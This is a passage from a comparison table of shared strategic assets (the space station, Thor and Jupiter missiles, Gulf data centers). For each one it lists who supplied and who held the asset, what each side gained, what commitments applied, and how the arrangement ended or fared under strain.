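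| Space station | Each partner gave and held | Each side's modules are worth much less without the other's | To run the station together | Threats in 2014 and 2022, but cooperation continued |
| Thor missiles | US gave; Britain held, with US warheads | Britain: early access to missiles. US: launch sites in range of Moscow | Not to fire without the other | No breakdown; retired by 1963 |
| Jupiter missiles | US gave; Turkey held, with US warheads | Turkey: a sign of US protection. US: later a bargaining chip | Not to fire without the other; US defense of Turkey | US secretly agreed with Moscow to remove them |
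| Gulf data centers | US companies gave; Gulf states hosted; Iran could strike | Owners: business in the region. Iran: nothing to capture, but a way to impose costs | None | Iran struck several; one in Bahrain more than once by its own account |
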